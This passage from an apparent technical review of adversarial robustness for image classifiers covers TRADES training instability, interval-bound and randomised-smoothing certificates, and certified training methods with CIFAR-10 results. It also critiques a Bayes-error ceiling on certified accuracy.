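This quantity estimates how much further the loss would rise if the attack moved from $x^k$ to the best point in $B(x)$, assuming the gradient stayed the same. It is close to zero when PGD has converged. In unstable runs it jumped within a single epoch, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed.

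Li and colleagues suspect that the TRADES penalty causes the instability. A network can lower this penalty by keeping its predictions stable under attack, or by making its loss surface so rugged that the attack fails to find harmful perturbations. In some unstable epochs, accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, which would not happen if the attack were effective. The gradient of the penalty also spiked, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed steady. These observations fit the explanation, but the detailed measurements come from very few runs.

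Some networks recovered without help after one unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch whenever the convergence measure had exceeded a threshold after the previous epoch. They also never selected a version of the network whose measure was above the threshold. For the previously unstable seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, and clean accuracy fell from 54.24% to 52.90%, which removed some of the apparent gain in clean accuracy.

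This matters for the low values of $\beta$ Pang and colleagues recommend, but it probably did not inflate their results. They reported accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. In Li and colleagues' experiments, no run at $\beta=3$ was unstable with batches of 512, the size Pang and colleagues used. But AutoAttack can also fail, as it did on the networks with dummy classes.

### Proofs from interval bounds

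A proof avoids searching for failures. Let $z_j(x')$ be the network's score for class $j$ at the perturbed point $x'$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the basic certificate for an input with label $y$:

$$\min_{x'\in B(x)}\big[z_y(x')-z_j(x')\big]>0\quad\text{for every } j\ne y .$$

If this holds, $y$ has the highest score everywhere in $B(x)$. Because the exact minimum takes too long to compute for large networks, verification programs usually compute a lower bound on it instead. A positive lower bound completes the proof.

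Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to get such a number:

1. Replace each pixel value with the interval from $x_i-\epsilon$ to $x_i+\epsilon$.
2. For each unit in the next layer, compute the lowest possible value by combining positive weights with the lower ends of the intervals and negative weights with the upper ends. Do the reverse for the highest possible value.
3. Apply the network's activation function to both ends. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.
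4. Continue to the last layer, and compute a lower bound on each difference between the score for $y$ and another score.

A network with inputs $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$ has hidden units $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and the correct class leads by $h_1-h_2-0.5$. Without a perturbation, the lead is 0.3. If each input can change by up to $\epsilon=0.05$, $h_1$ is at least 0.9 and $h_2$ is at most 0.3, so the lead is at least 0.1 and the input is certified.

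With $\epsilon=0.1$, $h_1$ is at least 0.8 and $h_2$ is at most 0.4. The bound is $-0.1$, so the proof fails. The network is still robust here, because $h_1-h_2=2x_2$ throughout the perturbation set and the lead never drops below 0.1. IBP cannot prove this because it bounds the two units separately. The lowest $h_1$ requires $x_1=0.5$ and the highest $h_2$ requires $x_1=0.7$, but $x_1$ cannot take both values at once. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

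Stronger verifiers use branch and bound. They split the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are active, and bound each case separately. This can settle every input eventually, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Proofs from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, certifies a different classifier built from the original network. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that the network gives most often to copies of the image with added Gaussian noise.

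1. Add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, and count the labels that the network assigns.
2. From the counts, compute a lower confidence limit $p$ for the probability of the most common label.
3. If $p>\tfrac12$, certify that label for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

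The radius comes from the most that a perturbation $\delta$ could reduce the label's probability. Adding $\delta$ to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by the same amount. Among all regions with probability $p$ under the original distribution, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$ loses the most probability. It retains $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

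Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and the network labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 90%, and the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by $t$ gives a perturbation of length $55t$, so this radius covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to about 1.5/255, and the method suits $\ell_2$ perturbations much better.

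The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the certified radius at this noise level and confidence is at most 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests a faster variant on small computers. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the variant certified 77.0% of CIFAR-10 inputs at an $\ell_1$ radius of 3.

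### Training networks that can be certified

Certified training minimises a loss based on the bounds themselves. If the attack finds $x_{\text{adv}}$, and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss computed from the interval bounds, then

$$L(x_{\text{adv}})\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B(x)}L(x')\;\le\;L_{\text{IBP}}(x).$$

Adversarial training lowers the left side and may leave the maximum high. IBP training lowers the right side, which makes proofs easy but penalizes the network for failures that cannot happen, as in the example with $\epsilon=0.1$. De Palma notes that the loosest bounds have still worked better in training than tighter ones, because they give a smoother loss. Later methods therefore mix IBP with an attack.

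SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* (2022), computes interval bounds over a smaller box inside $B(x)$, placed to contain the point that an attack finds. In the example, the attack might find the point $(0.6,0.3)$, where the lead is 0.1. A box of half the original radius that contains this point and stays inside $B(x)$ has its centre at $(0.6,0.35)$. IBP then gives a lead of at least 0, compared with $-0.1$ for the whole set. If the attack misses the worst point, the small box may miss it too, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. This doesn't affect the final certificate, because a verifier checks all of $B(x)$ after training.

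De Palma and colleagues, in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, generalised this idea. They call a loss expressive if a setting $\alpha$ moves it continuously, and without ever decreasing, from the attack loss at $\alpha=0$ to the IBP loss at $\alpha=1$. SABR meets this definition, and so do two simpler losses:

- MTL-IBP averages the losses: $(1-\alpha)L(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}}(x)$.
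- CC-IBP averages the score differences with the same weights and then computes the loss. In the example, $\alpha=0.25$ gives a lead of $0.75\times0.1+0.25\times(-0.1)=0.05$.

Two methods from 2026 add an adversarially trained teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist extends CC-IBP with a penalty that keeps the student's internal features close to the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with

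$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

This has the same form as the standard robust error, with the teacher's output replacing $p_d(y|x)$. The target is still the one for the original input, so the method keeps the local invariance requirement that SCORE was designed to remove.

Melis and colleagues collected the following CIFAR-10 results for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent.

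| Method | $\epsilon=2/255$ | $\epsilon=8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

At 2/255, SABR's clean accuracy is 10.4 points higher than IBP's, and its certified accuracy is 7.6 points higher. Both rose together, so loose bounds in training caused much of IBP's loss in clean accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by several points, but the certified accuracies of the ReLU networks are all within 0.6 points of each other. The 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's average certified accuracy is ±0.5 points at this radius, so the ranking is unreliable. SortNet does better at 8/255 because its architecture prevents the output from changing faster than the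 input.

The comparison between the two distillation methods also depends on the setup. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher at 2/255, CC-Dist had 59.80% certified accuracy and AD-CERT had 65.20%. De Palma's own six runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

Training for provable robustness still lowers clean accuracy substantially. De Palma's adversarially trained teachers had 88.23% clean accuracy at 2/255 and 78.16% at 8/255, which is 6.7 and 23.0 points higher than the certified students. All of these networks have seven layers and are much smaller than the leading adversarially trained ones.

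Networks with a limited rate of change are more common for $\ell_2$ perturbations. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to a billion parameters and reports better clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on nearly every measure. One earlier method had 73.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.1% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255. Beyond a certain size, enlarging the LipNeXt network raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, so *LipNeXt* adds generated images to counter this.

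*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, at $\ell_2$ radii from 0.25 to 1. The baselines come from a 2023 survey. The method starts from a pretrained network, which may explain some of its advantage.

### A ceiling derived from the Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that uncertain labels limit certified accuracy whatever the training method. The Bayes error is the error rate of the Bayes classifier, $\mathbb E[1-\max_k p_d(k|x)]$. Their calculation has four steps:

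1. Spread every input evenly over its perturbation set, and let it keep its label. This mixes the labels of nearby inputs and produces a new distribution $q$.
2. Give each point the label that is most probable under $q$, and spread these labels over the perturbation sets again.
3. Let $K$ be the set of points that now receive more than one label. These points lie near a boundary, so count all of them as failures.
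4. Everywhere else, count the errors that the best classifier for $q$ would make.

The resulting minimum error is

$$\zeta=\int_K q(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{outside }K}\Big(1-\max_k q(k|x)\Big)q(x)\,dx,$$

and the ceiling is $1-\zeta$. Zhang and Sun prove that the spreading in the first step can never reduce the Bayes error. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, it rose from 8.54% to 9.24%. The ceiling there was 85.72%, and a network trained with SABR reached 84.24%.

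For CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=2/255$, the ceiling on certified accuracy is 67.49%. Zhang and Sun's own SABR network reached 60.12%, and the best earlier result they cite was 62.84%. AD-CERT has since reached 65.08%, so if the ceiling is right, certified training has little room left to improve at this perturbation size.

The CIFAR-10 figure depends heavily on an estimate of the data distribution. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around each known image and adds up the clouds. With 3,072 coordinates and only a few thousand images per class, the width of the clouds largely determines how much the classes overlap. Without clouds, the same formula gives a ceiling of 100% for the training set. Yang and colleagues found that training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and the two rounds of spreading reach only 4/255, or 0.016,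 from each image. However, the training set isn't the true distribution either.

Zhang and Sun answer the argument from separated classes by saying that people disagree about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This disagreement is good evidence of uncertainty but weaker evidence about the size of the Bayes error, since ordinary networks match the test labels more than 95% of the time.

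The formula also seems too strict. The following counterexample is not in their paper. Suppose one class always has the input 0, the other always has the input 2.5, and $\epsilon=1$. A classifier that switches label at 1.25 is correct on both perturbation sets, so its robust accuracy is 100%. Spreading the inputs once covers the ranges from $-1$ to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5. After a second round of spreading, the labels overlap between 0.5 and 2. A quarter of the once-spread inputs lie in that overlap, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%. The formula counts the perturbation twice, once when it moves the inputs and again when it excludes points near the boundary.

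Attack results on CIFAR-10 also cast doubt on the 67.49% ceiling at 2/255. The most robust networks keep about 73% accuracy at 8/255, even under an adapted attack, and a network that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. The ceiling could therefore hold only if the attacks had missed failures on more than 5% of the test images. That is possible, but they would have to have missed that many on each of several heavily tested networks.

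### What the ceiling means if the label can move

The formula requires one label throughout the perturbation set. Zhang and Sun recognise that this tests consistency with the original label, which may be wrong at a neighbouring point. They therefore also consider a stricter requirement, that the classifier match every label that could occur in the perturbation set. An input with an uncertain label can then never count as robust.

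In the earlier two-point example, class 1 has a probability of 0.9 at $a$ and 0.6 at $b$. Both labels are uncertain, so the strict ceiling is 0%. Yet a classifier that always outputs class 1 is right 75% of the time, and no perturbation changes its output. On the half-moon data, the network's certified accuracy fell from 84.24% to almost zero when Zhang and Sun checked it against the labels of many sampled neighbours. If a label has a probability of 0.9, the chance that 100 independent draws all match it is about 0.003%.

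SCORE also lets the target change within $B(x)$, but it compares the classifier with the label distribution instead of with every possible draw. If mistakes are counted against the most probable label at $x'$, the Bayes classifier makes none, so the ceiling is 100%. Under Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive definition, which also counts ordinary mistakes, the ceiling is one minus the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, at between 3.1% and 5.2%, which would put this ceiling at 94.8% or higher. Most of the gap between 67.49% and 100% therefore comes from requiring a constant label within $B(x)$, at least on their estimate of the distribution.

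### A certificate for a moving label

To certify agreement with a reference labeller $c$, one would have to prove that

$$\min_{x'\in B(x)}\Big[z_{c(x')}(x')-\max_{j\ne c(x')}z_j(x')\Big]>0 .$$

If $c$ is constant on $B(x)$, this is the ordinary certificate. Existing verifiers therefore need no change under hard-label invariance, which Pang and colleagues assume when they count mistakes, as long as the ordinary certificate uses the most probable label.

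If $c$ changes within $B(x)$, the verifier needs an exact description of where it changes, and the network's boundary has to be in exactly the same place. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the labeller switches at 0.5, and the network switches at 0.501. They disagree on 0.1% of inputs, but with $\epsilon=0.05$, 10.1% of inputs are within $\epsilon$ of a point of disagreement and so cannot be certified. A usable definition would have to ignore points where the labeller is nearly undecided, and someone would have to choose how wide that zone is.

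Certifying probabilities avoids the sudden switch. The triangle inequality behind Pang and colleagues' bounds also applies to a single input. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of the top label is 0.9 at $x$, and it changes by at most 0.1 within $B(x)$. If we prove with interval bounds that the network's probability stays between 0.75 and 0.95 throughout $B(x)$, it differs from 0.9 by at most 0.15. The network's error at any perturbed point is then at most $0.15+0.1=0.25$.

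For photographs, both the 0.9 and the limit of 0.1 are unknown. Asking many people to label the image would give an estimate of the probability at $x$, but no number of labelled images can prove that the limit holds at all the points between them. The limit would have to come from an assumption about the labeller, and the certificate would be only as reliable as that assumption.
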